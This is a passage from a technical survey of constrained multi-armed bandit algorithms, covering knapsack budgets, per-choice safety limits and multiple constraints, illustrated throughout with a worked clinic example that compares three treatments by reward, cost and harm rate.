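5. Repeat from step 2 until a resource runs out.

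Suppose the clinic already knows the true averages. At the start, the ratios are 0.8/1.5 = 0.53 for A, 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for B and 0.2/0.6 = 0.33 for C, so it picks B. Each use of B takes 0.5 units of time and 0.4 of money, so the price of time rises slightly faster than the price of money. After about 50 rounds, the price of money is less than 5/6 of the price of time, and A has the higher ratio. One use of A then raises the relative price of money by as much as five uses of B lower it. From then on, the clinic uses A once in every six rounds, so it reaches the optimal mixture without solving a linear program. Its total reward is about 547.

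Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks*, turn this idea into a repeated game between two learning algorithms. One picks options to maximise

reward + λ·(B/T − cost)

and the other adjusts the price λ to make the same quantity small. If spending runs ahead of B/T per round, the second algorithm does better with a higher price, which makes expensive options less attractive to the first. The practical advantage is that almost any existing bandit algorithm can do the picking.

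Thompson sampling also fits this scheme. *Thompson Sampling for Constrained Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) gives an algorithm that randomly draws a reward estimate and a priced-cost estimate for each option, subtracts the second from the first, and picks the option with the largest result. Its regret bound matches the confidence-bound version's up to logarithmic factors. But the learner needs a scaling constant close to the best total reward divided by the budget. That ratio is 1.1 for the clinic, and a real clinic would not know it at the start.

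### How much reward learning costs

With OPT as the expected reward of the best policy, Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that the regret of PrimalDualBwK is at most about

√(K·OPT) + OPT·√(K/B)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. The problem that shows this is very plain. Every option earns 1 per round, and one of them uses slightly less of the resource than the others, so all the difficulty lies in learning the costs.

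For the clinic, with OPT set to 550, the formula gives about 83. The clinic would lose only 50 by using B throughout, so the theorem is no reason to prefer learning over committing to B. With 100 times as many rounds and 100 times the money, the formula grows only tenfold, to 830 out of 55,000, while committing to B would lose 5,000. The guarantee is therefore useful for a large website but nearly useless for a small trial, although a learner may do much better than its worst-case bound.

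In an ordinary bandit, regret can grow as slowly as log T if the best option is clearly better than the others. Sankararaman and Slivkins show that this carries over to budgets when there is only one resource besides time and the best mixture is a single option, perhaps with some rounds skipped. They prove that if either condition fails, regret of order √T is unavoidable for a wide range of problems. The clinic does not meet the second condition. Over 1,000 rounds, a single treatment is optimal only if the budget is at most 100 (C), exactly 400 (B), or at least 1,000 (A).

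Some papers do prove logarithmic bounds for mixtures, but those bounds have drawbacks. Flajolet and Jaillet's 2015 bounds grow exponentially with the number of resources, as *Reoptimization Algorithms for Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) points out. Sankararaman and Slivkins object that another such bound, from 2021, contains extra constants that raise it to at least √T wherever their own lower bound applies.

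### When the money runs out early

Even a clinic that knows the best mixture loses some reward to chance. Suppose it rolls a die for each patient and gives A on a six. Its spending over 1,000 patients averages 500, with a standard deviation of about 7. In roughly half the runs the money runs out before the last patient, and in most of the others some is left over. At the shadow prices, the clinic loses about 3 units of reward on average. Flajolet and Jaillet proved that any fixed mixture loses reward of order √T this way, unless all options cost the same fixed amount.

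The clinic can fix this by adjusting the mixture to its remaining budget. If it reaches the halfway point with 260 left instead of 250, it can spend 0.52 per round from then on, so it raises A's share from one in six to one in five.

Chance matters more when the budget is small compared with the number of rounds. Over T rounds, random variation in spending is typically of order √T, so it can use up a budget of that size by itself. *Small Total-Cost Constraints in Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks, with Application to Fairness* (Chzhen and colleagues, 2023) uses such a small budget to limit the difference in average costs between two groups of people. A limit much looser than the differences that would arise by chance would permit real unfairness.

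Earlier methods for problems with context needed a budget of at least order T^(3/4), because they spent an initial stage estimating how valuable money was. For a million rounds, that is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. Chzhen and colleagues brought the requirement down to √T, but their learner must know in advance how far below the budget some policy can stay. Guo and Liu (2025), in *On Stochastic Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks in Small Budget Regime*, remove the need for this knowledge. Their learner keeps a running total Q of overspending:

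Q ← max(0, Q + cost − b)

where b = B/T is the budget per round and the cost is a lower confidence bound. It picks the option with the highest value of V·reward − Q·cost, where V = b√T. The price of money is therefore Q/V, and it reacts faster when the budget is small.

With the clinic's true averages, V is about 15.8. The price starts at zero, so the clinic begins by using A 16 times, which pushes the price just above 0.5. After that it uses A about once every six rounds. It never makes up for the early overspending, so the money runs out about 16 rounds before the end, and the total reward is about 545.

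Guo and Liu's bound is of order (1 + ν/(δb))·√T, where ν is the best average reward per round and δ measures how much room the budget leaves. Even if δ is 1, the second term equals √T/B times the best total reward. At a budget of √T, that is 100% of the best total reward, so the bound guarantees nothing. At a budget of 10√T, it is about 10%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Liu (2025), in *On Preference-based Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks*, proves a bound of similar form for learners that receive preferences instead of numerical rewards, and it has the same weakness at the smallest budgets. If no policy can stay strictly below the budget, Guo and Liu still prove a bound, but it allows regret to grow like T^(3/4).

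### Budgets that must hold at every moment

A total budget allows the clinic to spend everything in the first half. Elumar, Tekin and Yağan (2025), in *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks*, study a stricter rule, under which total spending after t rounds cannot exceed c·t for any t. This rule applies to a satellite that stores solar power in a battery, or a factory that can sell only what it has already made.

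With c = 0.5, the clinic cannot start with A, which costs 1.0. But each use of B saves 0.1, so five uses of B cover the extra 0.5 that A needs. Repeating five Bs and then one A satisfies the limit in every round and still earns an average of 0.55 per round. With known, fixed costs, the stricter rule therefore doesn't reduce what the clinic earns per round. It prevents early overspending but still lets the clinic use savings from earlier rounds on expensive ones later.

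Random costs make it harder. To be certain of staying within the limit, the learner has to skip any round in which a cost of 1, the maximum, would break it. Elumar and colleagues show that simply adding this skip rule to a standard method works poorly, because the method keeps spending close to the limit and then has to skip. Their own algorithm, SUAK, deliberately spends a little less than it could. If it is unsure whether an option's mean cost lies above or below c, it tests that option first. Otherwise it solves the optimistic linear program, and if the solution mixes two options, it chooses between them according to how much it has saved beyond a cushion of

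ln t / ω², with ω = δ / (2 + δ − c)

Here δ is an estimate of the smallest gap between any option's mean cost and c. In ten simulated runs of 500,000 rounds, SUAK lost less reward and skipped far fewer rounds than the standard method with a skip rule.

Elumar and colleagues prove that SUAK's regret grows only logarithmically, even when the best plan is a mixture. The constants are again the problem. B's cost of 0.4 is only 0.1 below the limit, so δ is 0.1 and ω is 0.0625. By round 1,000 the cushion is about 1,770, more than three times the clinic's entire budget. As long as the cushion is out of reach, SUAK uses A with probability 0.0625 instead of 1/6, and the clinic would need some 44,000 rounds to save enough. The first term of the regret bound, K·ln T/(δ³Δ), comes to more than 400,000 for a clinic that can earn at most 550. (Δ is the gap between the best plan and the next best, here 0.05.)

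### Spend or save

So far, rewards and costs have come from fixed distributions. In the adversarial setting, where they can change in any way, the learner must decide how much of its budget to save for a future it cannot predict, and no amount of exploration solves this problem.

Immorlica and colleagues show this with two options, 1,000 rounds and a budget of 500 (they use T and T/2). One option is to do nothing. The other always costs 1 and earns 0.5 in each of the first 500 rounds, then either 1 in every remaining round or 0 in every remaining round. The benchmark is the best fixed mixture of the two options, chosen with hindsight. It earns 375 by spending the budget evenly if the later rewards are 1, and 250 by spending it all in the first half if they are 0.

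Suppose the learner spends x in the first half. If the second half is good, it earns at most 500 − x/2, so its regret is at least x/2 − 125. If the second half is bad, it earns at most x/2, so its regret is at least 250 − x/2. The larger of these two bounds is smallest at x = 375, where both equal 62.5. Doubling both the rounds and the budget doubles the regret, so regret in the worse case is always at least T/16 and the average loss per round does not shrink towards zero.

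Immorlica and colleagues respond by measuring success with the competitive ratio, which is the benchmark's reward divided by the learner's. In the example, the best choice is x = 400, which earns 300 when the benchmark earns 375 and 200 when the benchmark earns 250, a ratio of 5/4 in both cases. Longer chains of such dilemmas force a higher ratio. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can guarantee a ratio better than order log T, and they give an algorithm that achieves this order.

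*Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) proves that a price-based learner can earn at least a fraction B/T of what the best single option would have earned with no budget, minus a term that grows more slowly than T. This fraction is constant if the budget B is a fixed share of T. With a budget of T/2, for example, using that option half the time and doing nothing otherwise earns half the reward and, on average, stays within the budget in every round. The fraction is higher when resources grow back, and would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 if doing nothing restored 0.25 units per round. Half the reward is still a weak guarantee for a clinic that could have earned nearly all of it under stable conditions.

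### Comparing with steadier spenders

Another response is to choose a fairer benchmark. Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints*, compare the learner only with strategies that spread their spending fairly evenly. They measure unevenness by the "earth mover's distance", which is the amount of spending that would have to move to make it even, multiplied by the number of rounds it would move. A strategy that spends all 500 in the first half is very uneven, because 250 units would have to move 500 rounds each, a distance of 125,000, or T²/8. They prove that regret can grow more slowly than T as long as this distance grows more slowly than T². Their algorithm again uses a price, but changes it only gradually, so small shifts in the timing of spending hardly matter.

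In October 2026, Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning*, replaced this distance with a simpler and more accurate one. At each moment, compare how much a strategy has spent so far with how much a reference schedule has spent. The largest gap at any time is D:

D = max over t of |Σ (cₛ − bₛ)|, summed over rounds s = 1 to t

where cₛ is the strategy's spending in round s and bₛ is the schedule's. If the learner competes with F strategies that all stay within D of the schedule, the achievable regret is of order (D + √T)·√(log F). If the learner sees the current rewards and costs before it chooses, and can choose fractions of options, the √T disappears. Both bounds match what is provably unavoidable, up to constants. They assume that an option's reward is at most a fixed multiple of its cost, apart from a small allowance. In the spend-or-save example,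 spending everything in the first half gives D = 250 against an even schedule, or T/4, so regret has to grow in proportion to T.

In their example, a stream of balls alternates between red and blue. Each ball has a value between 0 and 1, and the learner may take at most half of the balls. Its regret is measured against the better of two strategies, taking all the red balls or all the blue ones. The cumulative spending of the two strategies never differs by more than one ball, so D is tiny. If the learner can see each ball's value first and take a fraction of the ball, its regret stays below a constant however long the stream is. If it must decide before seeing the value, regret of order √T is unavoidable, because random values will put one colour ahead by about that much.

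Braverman and colleagues compare both the learner's reward and its spending with the same mixture of the two strategies. The usual approach would penalise the learner for deviating from an even pace of half a ball per round. In any round where the learner takes exactly the fraction this mixture would take, neither gap grows. In each round, the algorithm chooses the fraction that does best against the least favourable combination of mixture and price.

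The improvement is large when the colours come in blocks. With a million balls in alternating blocks of 100, the earlier bound is of order √(100 × 1,000,000) = 10,000. The new bound is of order 100 if the learner sees each value first, and 1,100 if it does not.

These results do not yet apply to the clinic, because they assume full feedback, meaning that the learner finds out after each round what every option would have earned and cost. The clinic sees only the result of the treatment it gave. It also cannot give a patient 0.3 of one treatment and 0.7 of another. When the learner must instead draw a single option at random, the guarantee gains an extra term of order √T, even if the learner sees all the rewards and costs in advance.

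## Proofs about safety limits on each choice

Underestimating costs is tolerable under a total budget because the learner must stop when the budget runs out. A harm limit on every choice has no such safeguard. The learner has to find out how risky a treatment is from patients who are exposed to that risk.

### Testing a treatment that might be unsafe

Suppose the clinic knows from long use that C has a harm rate of 0.01, but knows nothing about B. To be 95% confident that B's harm rate is below 0.05, the clinic needs to see at least 59 patients take B without harm. If the rate were exactly 0.05, the chance of n harmless uses in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 59.

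This test often rejects safe treatments. B's true harm rate is 0.02, so it has only a 30% chance of completing 59 uses without an injury, and even C would fail nearly half the time. A test that allows one injury needs 93 uses, and B passes it 44% of the time. The clinic would need several hundred uses for B to pass reliably.

The test must also respect the limit. Under an average limit of 0.05, as worked out earlier, the clinic can give an untested treatment in only about one round in 25 and must give C in the rest, so 59 uses of B take about 1,460 rounds. The other 1,401 patients receive C, which earns 0.3 less than B, for a total loss of about 420 units of reward. A clinic with 600 patients could not complete the test.

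The clinic can go faster by raising B's share as the results come in. After 20 harmless uses, the 95% upper bound on B's harm rate is 0.14, and its share can rise from 4% to 31%. If no injury occurs, 59 uses then fit into about 250 rounds, although a clinic that checks after every patient should use somewhat wider margins than these. Pacchiano and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for plain bandits. In each round it computes an upper confidence bound on every option's reward and on its harm rate, then solves a linear program for the best mixture that stays within the limit. They prove that its regret is of order

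((1 − r₀) / (τ − c₀)) · √(KT)

where r₀ and c₀ are the reward and harm rate of the known-safe option and τ is the limit. With C as the known-safe option, the fraction is 0.8/0.04 = 20. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about 1,100 for 1,000 rounds, which is more than the clinic could earn. For a million rounds it is about 35,000, or 6% of what the best mixture would earn.

All of this satisfies a limit on average but not on each choice, because a patient randomly assigned the untested treatment gets the full dose of something that might injure everyone who takes it.

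### Diluting a treatment instead of rationing it

To keep every choice within a safety limit, an algorithm needs a way to learn about risky options from safer ones. Pacchiano and colleagues assume the set of options is "star-convex" around the known-safe option, which means every point on the straight line from the known-safe option to any other option is also available. They also assume reward and harm change linearly along each of these lines.

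Suppose the clinic can dilute A or B with C. A patient might receive a fraction x of the usual dose of A and a fraction 1 − x of the usual dose of C. Under the linear assumption, this blend has a reward of 0.2 + 0.6x and a harm rate of 0.01 + 0.09x. Unlike a mixture, a blend is a single option, so everyone who receives it faces the same risk. If u is the upper bound on A's harm rate, the largest dose that the clinic can be sure is safe is

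x = (0.05 − 0.01) / (u − 0.01)

At the start u is 1, so x is 0.04. This is the same 4% as before, but now every patient gets 4% of a full dose, instead of 4% of patients getting a full dose. As the clinic learns more, u falls and the dose can rise to 8% when u is 0.5, 21% when u is 0.2, and 44% if u reaches the true value of 0.10.

The extra protection for each patient slows learning. If the noise in the results is equally large at every dose, the information from one patient is proportional to the square of the dose. A patient on a 4% dose therefore provides about 1/600 as much information about A as a patient on a full dose. Giving one patient in 25 the full dose provides about 25 times as much information per round as giving every patient a 4% dose.

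### Staying close to a baseline

The simplest per-choice limits are floors on reward. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, require the expected reward of each choice to stay above a threshold b. The learner starts with a baseline option whose expected reward is at least b₀, and b₀ is greater than b. The difference b₀ − b is its "exploration budget" for each round. When the learner explores, it uses the blend

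(1 − ρ) · safe option + ρ · random option

where ρ is small enough that even the worst random option cannot bring the reward below b. In their simulation the baseline earns 2.24 and the floor is 80% of that, so ρ is 0.224. The learner switches to the option that looks best only if a lower confidence bound on its reward clears the floor and the learner has explored enough in every direction. As it learns, it also replaces the baseline with better safe options and explores around those.

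The method has a proven upper bound on regret of order √T·log T. In 250 simulated runs, it never fell below the safety floor. An older method that guarantees only the cumulative reward fell below the floor early on, though it had less regret at first.

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) uses Thompson sampling for the same problem and needs at most on the order of log T of these cautious rounds, compared with √T for Khezeli and Bitar. The constant can be large, however, because the bound grows like 1/α⁴, where α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the learner may give up. Cutting α from 20% to 10% can therefore raise the bound sixteenfold. Not knowing the baseline's reward in advance matters less, and multiplies the main term by about (2 − α)², or 3.2 at α = 0.2.

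A reward floor does not limit harm. If B is the baseline, A easily meets any such floor because its reward is higher, but A injures five times as many patients. Moradipari and colleagues also give a version with a separate safety measure, which the learner observes after each choice.

Reward floors are also easier to learn under than harm ceilings. The option with the highest reward always satisfies the floor, so a cautious learner will eventually allow it. With a harm ceiling, the best permitted option may lie exactly on the limit, and a learner that keeps a safety margin can only approach it.

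### Expanding the safe set under a harm limit

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, proved some of the first regret bounds for ceilings of this kind. Their learner observes only losses, not the risk itself, but both depend on the same unknown quantities. For example, electricity demand might determine both the cost of running a power grid and the load on its lines.

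In its first phase, the algorithm picks at random among options that would be safe under any possible values of the unknown quantities. In its second, it picks the option with the best optimistic estimate among those that are safe for every value still consistent with the data. The first phase is necessary because the true best option may lie outside the estimated safe set, and the learner would then lose reward in every round. Amani and colleagues call this loss the "regret of safety".

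The required length of the first phase depends on the safety gap, the distance between the best option's risk and the limit. If the gap is positive and the learner knows its size, a phase of order log T is long enough, though the length also grows with one over the square of the gap. Total regret is then of order √T. If the gap is zero or unknown, the regret guarantee weakens to order T^(2/3). For the clinic, the best safe option is B at full strength, with a gap of 0.03. If the clinic had only A and C, the best blend would be 44% A, which is exactly on the limit, so the gap would be zero.

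Pacchiano and colleagues achieve √T without a separate first phase, in a setting where the learner does observe harm. Each round has four steps:

1. Estimate how reward and harm depend on the option, using least squares.
2. For every option, add a margin to the estimated harm, and keep the options that still meet the limit.
3. For every option that remains, add a wider margin to the estimated reward, and pick the highest total.
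4. Observe the reward and the harm, and update the estimates.

Suppose that after some rounds the upper bounds on harm are 0.20 for A and 0.06 for B, and the upper bounds on reward are 1.0 and 0.7. The strongest permitted blends with C are 21% A and 79% C, or 80% B and 20% C. Their optimistic rewards are about 0.37 and 0.60, so the next patient receives the blend with B. This patient's true risk is 0.018. Once the upper bound on B's harm falls below 0.05, the clinic can give B at full strength. The calculation is quick because the options lie on a few lines from C, and the highest optimistic reward on each line is at one end of its permitted stretch. For more complicated sets of options, nobody knows an efficient general method for step 3.

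The wider margin in step 3 is the main idea of the proof. Suppose uncertainty about harm keeps the best option out of the estimated safe set. The learner can still dilute that option until it is allowed, which lowers the reward. The same uncertainty, multiplied by a large enough factor and added to the reward, makes up for the loss. The diluted option's optimistic reward is then at least the best option's true reward, so the learner either picks something good or picks something it will learn from. The required factor is

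1 + 2(1 − r₀) / (τ − c₀)

which is 41 with C as the known-safe option.

The resulting regret is of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀))·d√T, where d is the number of features that describe an option. With d = 3, that is about 2,000 for 1,000 rounds and 63,000 for a million. The figure for 1,000 rounds is again useless to a small clinic. The clinic also has to know C's harm rate. Otherwise, it must first use C repeatedly to measure that rate, which causes regret of order log T·(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)². The fraction alone is 500, as much as B would earn in 1,000 rounds.

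Some of this loss is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for any learner there is a problem in which regret is at least (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²), provided there are enough rounds. With C's numbers, this lower bound is about 24 units of reward and applies from about 13,600 rounds. Halving the distance between C's harm rate and the limit would quadruple the bound. If that distance shrinks as fast as 1/√T and the known-safe option earns at most half the maximum reward, every learner's worst-case regret grows in proportion to T. It is not known whether any method can match the squared term in general.

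*Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) proves better bounds for easier problems, where the options are well separated or the set of options consists of finitely many lines from a central point, like the clinic's. The paper also extends the approach from linear limits to convex ones.

### Being optimistic about risk

The opposite approach permits an option until the data show that it is unsafe. *Constrained learning in the bandit setting* (Chen, 2024) calls this "doubly optimistic" because the learner uses an upper bound on reward and a lower bound on harm. The approach needs no known-safe option and no relation between options, so it works for three unrelated treatments.

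At the start, every treatment's lower bound on harm is zero, so the clinic excludes none of them. Suppose the clinic settles on A, which has the highest reward, and A injures exactly one patient in ten. After 80 uses and 8 injuries, the clinic can be 95% confident that A's harm rate is above the limit of 0.05, so it drops A. A treatment at the limit would have injured 4 of those patients, so the expected violation is 4 injuries. The clinic has lost no reward in the meantime, because A's reward is higher than B's.

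Chen proves that in a plain bandit both regret and positive violation can grow as slowly as log T. Log T only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million, so most of the harm comes early. That may be acceptable if the harm is an irritating advertisement, but it is much harder to defend in a clinical trial, Chen's motivating example, where the harm falls on the first patients. Investigators would normally want evidence of safety before giving 80 people the full dose.

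When the learner can choose any point on a line, the violation is larger. Chen's bounds for linear problems still keep regret logarithmic, but violation can range from log T to √T. Gangrade and Saligrama cite a lower bound under which regret and violation cannot both grow more slowly than √T. The learner can eventually tell which side of the limit each separate treatment lies on, but with a continuous dose it has to find the exact point where harm reaches 0.05. After t rounds, its estimate of that point is typically off by about 1/√t. Too high a dose causes violation and too low a dose causes regret, and over T rounds these errors add up to about 2√T.

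### Sampling the risk as well as the reward

Confidence bounds on both reward and harm can make each decision very slow to compute. For linear problems with soft limits, every earlier method that Gangrade and Saligrama know of has to solve an NP-hard problem, for which no efficient general method is known. Their alternative, constrained linear Thompson sampling (COLTS), adds random noise to the estimates of both reward and harm, then finds the best option as if the noisy values were true. This requires solving only a linear program if the other restrictions on the options are also linear.

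When there are many limits, sampling the harm separately for each one can make the best option look unsafe in almost every round. If each draw had an even chance of making it look unsafe, then with ten independent limits it would look safe on all of them in only about one round in 1,000. COLTS avoids this by using the same noise for the reward and every harm, adding it to the reward and subtracting it from each harm. A single draw can then make an option look both more rewarding and safer on every limit, and Gangrade and Saligrama prove that this happens often enough for the learner to keep exploring.

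Take blends of A and C, and suppose the current estimates for A are a reward of 0.80 and a harm rate of 0.10. If the noise is 0.03, the sampled values are 0.83 and 0.07, and the highest dose of A that appears safe is 67%. What happens next depends on the version:

- S-COLTS, for hard limits, scales the choice back towards a known-safe option until the upper bound on harm meets the limit. If that bound is 0.16 for A, the patient receives a 27% dose.
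- E-COLTS uses the 67% dose as it stands, which has a true harm rate of 0.07. It also explores at random in a few rounds, and it requires some option to lie strictly inside the limits, though the learner need not know which.
- R-COLTS draws several samples, in a number proportional to log T, and uses the one that promises the highest reward. It requires only that some option meets the limits.

COLTS assumes the clinic can blend any treatments, including A with B. The best single option is then to give every patient a blend of 3/8 A and 5/8 B, which has a reward of 0.61. In the table, R is 1 plus the ratio of the known-safe option's shortfall in reward to its distance from the limit. For C, R is about 11.

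| Method | What it needs | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic confidence bounds | Known-safe option | R·d√T | 0 |
| S-COLTS | Known-safe option | R·d^1.5·√T | 0 |
| Doubly optimistic bounds | Some option meets the limits | d√T | d√T |
| R-COLTS | Some option meets the limits | d^1.5·√T | d^1.5·√T |

The faster computation therefore weakens the guarantees by a factor of √d. The factor R appears in every known regret bound for hard limits, and Gangrade and Saligrama describe it as a consequence of always being safe. E-COLTS has a similar factor, but its regret bound also contains d divided by the fourth power of an option's distance from the limit. Treatment C is the furthest inside the limit, at 0.04, so with d = 3 this term alone exceeds a million. The guarantee for R-COLTS is more useful for all but the largest systems.

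### Limits on the cost that actually occurs

All of these limits apply to expected harm or cost. For an injury that either happens or does not, this is equivalent to limiting the outcome, because a harm rate of at most 0.05 means at least a 95% chance of no injury. Limits on the expected value and limits on the outcome differ for quantities that vary by degree, such as toxicity or money.

Dragazis and Pacchiano model a dose that scales the reward, the cost and the noise in both by the same known function. If that function is simply the dose x, their learner permits a dose only if

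x · (mean cost at full dose + κ·√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ limit

where κ measures the noise and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding the limit. B's cost in the earlier example had a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so it went over 0.5 in about 16 rounds out of 100. With δ at 0.05, the formula caps B at 78% of its usual dose. The reward falls from 0.50 to 0.39, and the cost exceeds 0.5 in fewer than 1 round in 100, well below the 5 that the user allowed. The formula is this cautious because it has to cover many noise distributions. A clinic that knew the noise was normal could use an 89% dose.

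The mean cost is unknown, so the learner uses an upper confidence bound on it. The learner does not need to be given a safe option, because a dose of zero is always safe and the assumed bounds on the unknown quantities also allow a small positive dose at the start. Regret is of order d√T. In simulations with limits from 0.1 to 1.0, the method exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a method that limits the expected cost.

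The model makes exploration unusually easy because the noise shrinks in proportion to the dose. Dividing the observed cost by the dose therefore gives an equally precise estimate at any dose above zero, and the learner gets as much information from a patient who receives 1% of a dose as from one who receives all of it. This is unlikely to be true of real toxicity tests, where some of the variation comes from the laboratory or the patient's other illnesses and does not shrink with the dose. With such noise, small doses would again provide very little information.

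### Finding the best safe policy

A clinic may want to run a trial and then recommend one policy permanently, in which case only the quality of the recommendation and the length of the trial matter. *Safely Optimal* (Das, Azize and Basu, ICML 2026) shows that identifying the exact best policy under unknown limits is statistically unstable.

The clinic's average harm limit helps show why. Leaving the budget aside, the best mixture gives A to 3/8 of patients and B to the rest, and its harm rate is exactly 0.05. If A's true harm rate were 0.1001 instead of 0.1000, this mixture would be unsafe, and no finite trial can rule out an error that small.

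Das and colleagues therefore look for a policy that is safe and within a tolerance ε of the best reward. Giving A to 35% of patients reduces the reward by 0.0075 and lowers the harm rate to 0.048. To be 95% confident that this policy meets the limit, the clinic would typically need about 26,000 patients, even if it divided them between A and B as efficiently as possible. With a tolerance of 0.03, it could give A to 27.5% of patients, which lowers the harm rate to 0.042, and about 1,400 patients would be enough.

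They prove lower bounds on how long any such trial must be, for unrelated options and for linear ones. Their method, PRUNE, puts its current estimates into the lower bound, calculates which options to sample most, and repeats until it meets a stopping rule. As the required confidence approaches certainty, no method can need substantially fewer samples than PRUNE.

A trial can be unsafe even if the option it recommends is safe. In the trial of 26,000 patients, the most efficient split gives A to 54% of them, for an average harm rate of 0.063. Gangrade and Saligrama note that research on this task usually treats safety as a soft limit. Some of this research also loosens the requirements on the recommendation. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) describes the typical aim as finding options that are nearly safe and nearly optimal.

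### What the proofs assume

The pessimistic methods are guaranteed to be safe only if their model of how risk changes between options is correct. Suppose the harm rate of a blend of A and C at dose x is really 0.01 + 0.3x², which rises slowly at first and then steeply. At a 20% dose it is 0.022. A straight line through that point and C reaches the 0.05 limit at a dose of 67%, where the true harm rate is 0.14. The true safe maximum is 37%. A learner that raises the dose in small steps might notice the curve in time, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will. Pacchiano and colleagues extend their results to non-linear models, as do Dragazis and Pacchiano, but the learner still needs a list of candidate models that includes the true one. It also needs valid bounds on the noise and on the size of the unknown quantities. A harm rate cannot exceed 1, but toxicity has no natural ceiling, and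 if the assumed ceiling is too low, even the first dose may be unsafe.

The proofs also assume that each option's risk stays the same. Suppose B has injured 20 of its first 1,000 patients when a manufacturing fault raises its harm rate to 0.08. A learner that pools all its records would give B to about 570 more patients, injuring about 46 of them, before the upper bound passed 0.05. Using only recent records would reveal the change sooner, but it would also widen the margins and make the learner more cautious even when nothing had changed.

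Finally, recorded harm must match real harm, apart from random noise. If staff record only 40% of injuries, A's harm rate appears to be 0.04. With few records, the upper bound still excludes A. After about 1,000 full-dose records, from this clinic or elsewhere, the bound falls below 0.05 and the learner admits A. Further records strengthen the mistaken conclusion that A is within the limit.

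## Proofs about several limits at once

A clinic with both a budget and a harm limit has three main ways to combine them. One is to keep only the choices that meet every limit. With per-choice limits of 0.05 on harm and 0.5 on cost, A fails both, while B and C pass both. Another, for average limits, is to find the best mixture that meets every limit, which is again a linear program.

Another way is to give each limit its own shadow price. The learner picks the option with the highest

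reward − λ_cost · cost − λ_harm · harm

and adjusts both prices as it goes, as the price-based methods for total budgets do. The remaining way is to filter for safety first and then price the budget among the options that survive, as one of the language-model routers described later does.

### Which limit binds

With average limits of 0.05 on harm and 0.5 on cost, the budget binds, as shown earlier. A's share is 1/6 and the reward is 0.55. The Lagrange multiplier is 0.5 for the budget and zero for harm, because a looser harm limit would not raise the reward.

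If the harm limit falls to 0.03, safety binds instead. A's share can be at most 1/8, since 0.02 + 0.08/8 = 0.03. The reward is 0.5375, and the clinic spends only 0.475 per round. Money now has a price of zero, and the price of harm is the one at which A and B are equally attractive:

0.8 − 0.10λ = 0.5 − 0.02λ, so λ = 3.75

Over 1,000 patients, allowing one more expected injury would add 3.75 units of reward.

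The changeover comes at a harm limit of 1/30, where both limits bind. At that point, any multipliers satisfying 0.6·λ_cost + 0.08·λ_harm = 0.3 make A and B equally attractive, so the learned multipliers can drift far while the best mixture stays the same. Near this point, the multipliers are a poor guide to which limit is reducing the clinic's reward.

If the learner filters for safety first instead, A is excluded and B becomes the best choice for everyone. The price of money then falls from 0.5 to zero, because extra money can't buy anything better. A price learned before the filter can therefore be too high afterwards. In this example, B still beats C at a price of 0.5, but at any price above 1 the learner would choose C even though B is better.

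Weighing harm against reward also means accepting that enough reward can justify an injury. A filter doesn't allow this tradeoff, so it suits harms that the clinic won't accept for any reward.

In this example the cheaper treatments are also the safer ones, so switching treatments to meet one limit never breaks the other. If the safest treatment were the most expensive, perhaps because it needed constant monitoring, replacing A with it could break the budget. The clinic would then have to solve for both limits together.

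### A budget that stops the process and a harm limit that does not

Cayci, Zheng and Eryilmaz (2021), in *A Lyapunov-Based Methodology for Constrained Optimization with Bandit Feedback*, combine a total budget with an average limit on a penalty such as harm. Only the budget stops the process, so their learner tracks the penalty with a running total, much as Guo and Liu's learner tracks overspending:

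Q ← max(0, Q + harm − (c − δ)·cost)

where c is the permitted harm per unit of money and δ is a safety margin. If the learner knows the averages, it picks the option with the highest value of (V·reward − Q·harm)/cost, where V is a constant that sets the weight on reward. If it does not, it uses estimates with confidence bounds.

The limit is on harm per unit of money, so it can rank treatments very differently from a limit on harm per patient. C is the safest treatment per patient, but 500 units of money buy 5,000 uses of C or 500 uses of A, and either would injure about 50 people. Spending the same amount on B would injure about 25. With a limit of 0.08 injuries per unit of money and no limit on rounds, the best plan is to spend 300 on C and 200 on B, which earns 850 and injures 40 people. For the limit to apply per patient, the budget would have to count patients instead of money.

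Cayci and colleagues prove that regret is of order √(KB log B) for a budget B, and that expected violation is zero if the budget is large enough. Their proof assumes that at least one option stays strictly below the penalty limit. The safety margin is of order √(log B / B). Ignoring constants, the margin is 0.005 for a budget of 500,000 and 0.11 for a budget of 500, which is more than the whole limit of 0.08.

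### When few options are left, or none

As the harm limit tightens, the choices shrink. In the table below, the average budget stays at 0.5.

| Harm limit | Permitted on every choice | Best reward | Best mixture under average limits | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | B, C | 0.50 | 1/6 A, 5/6 B | 0.55 |
| 0.03 | B, C | 0.50 | 1/8 A, 7/8 B | 0.5375 |
| 0.015 | C | 0.20 | 1/2 B, 1/2 C | 0.35 |
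| 0.005 | none | – | none | – |

With a harm limit of 0.005, no mixture of treatments meets the limit either, because every treatment has a harm rate of at least 0.01. A filter then returns nothing, so the clinic needs a fallback outside the list, such as giving no treatment.

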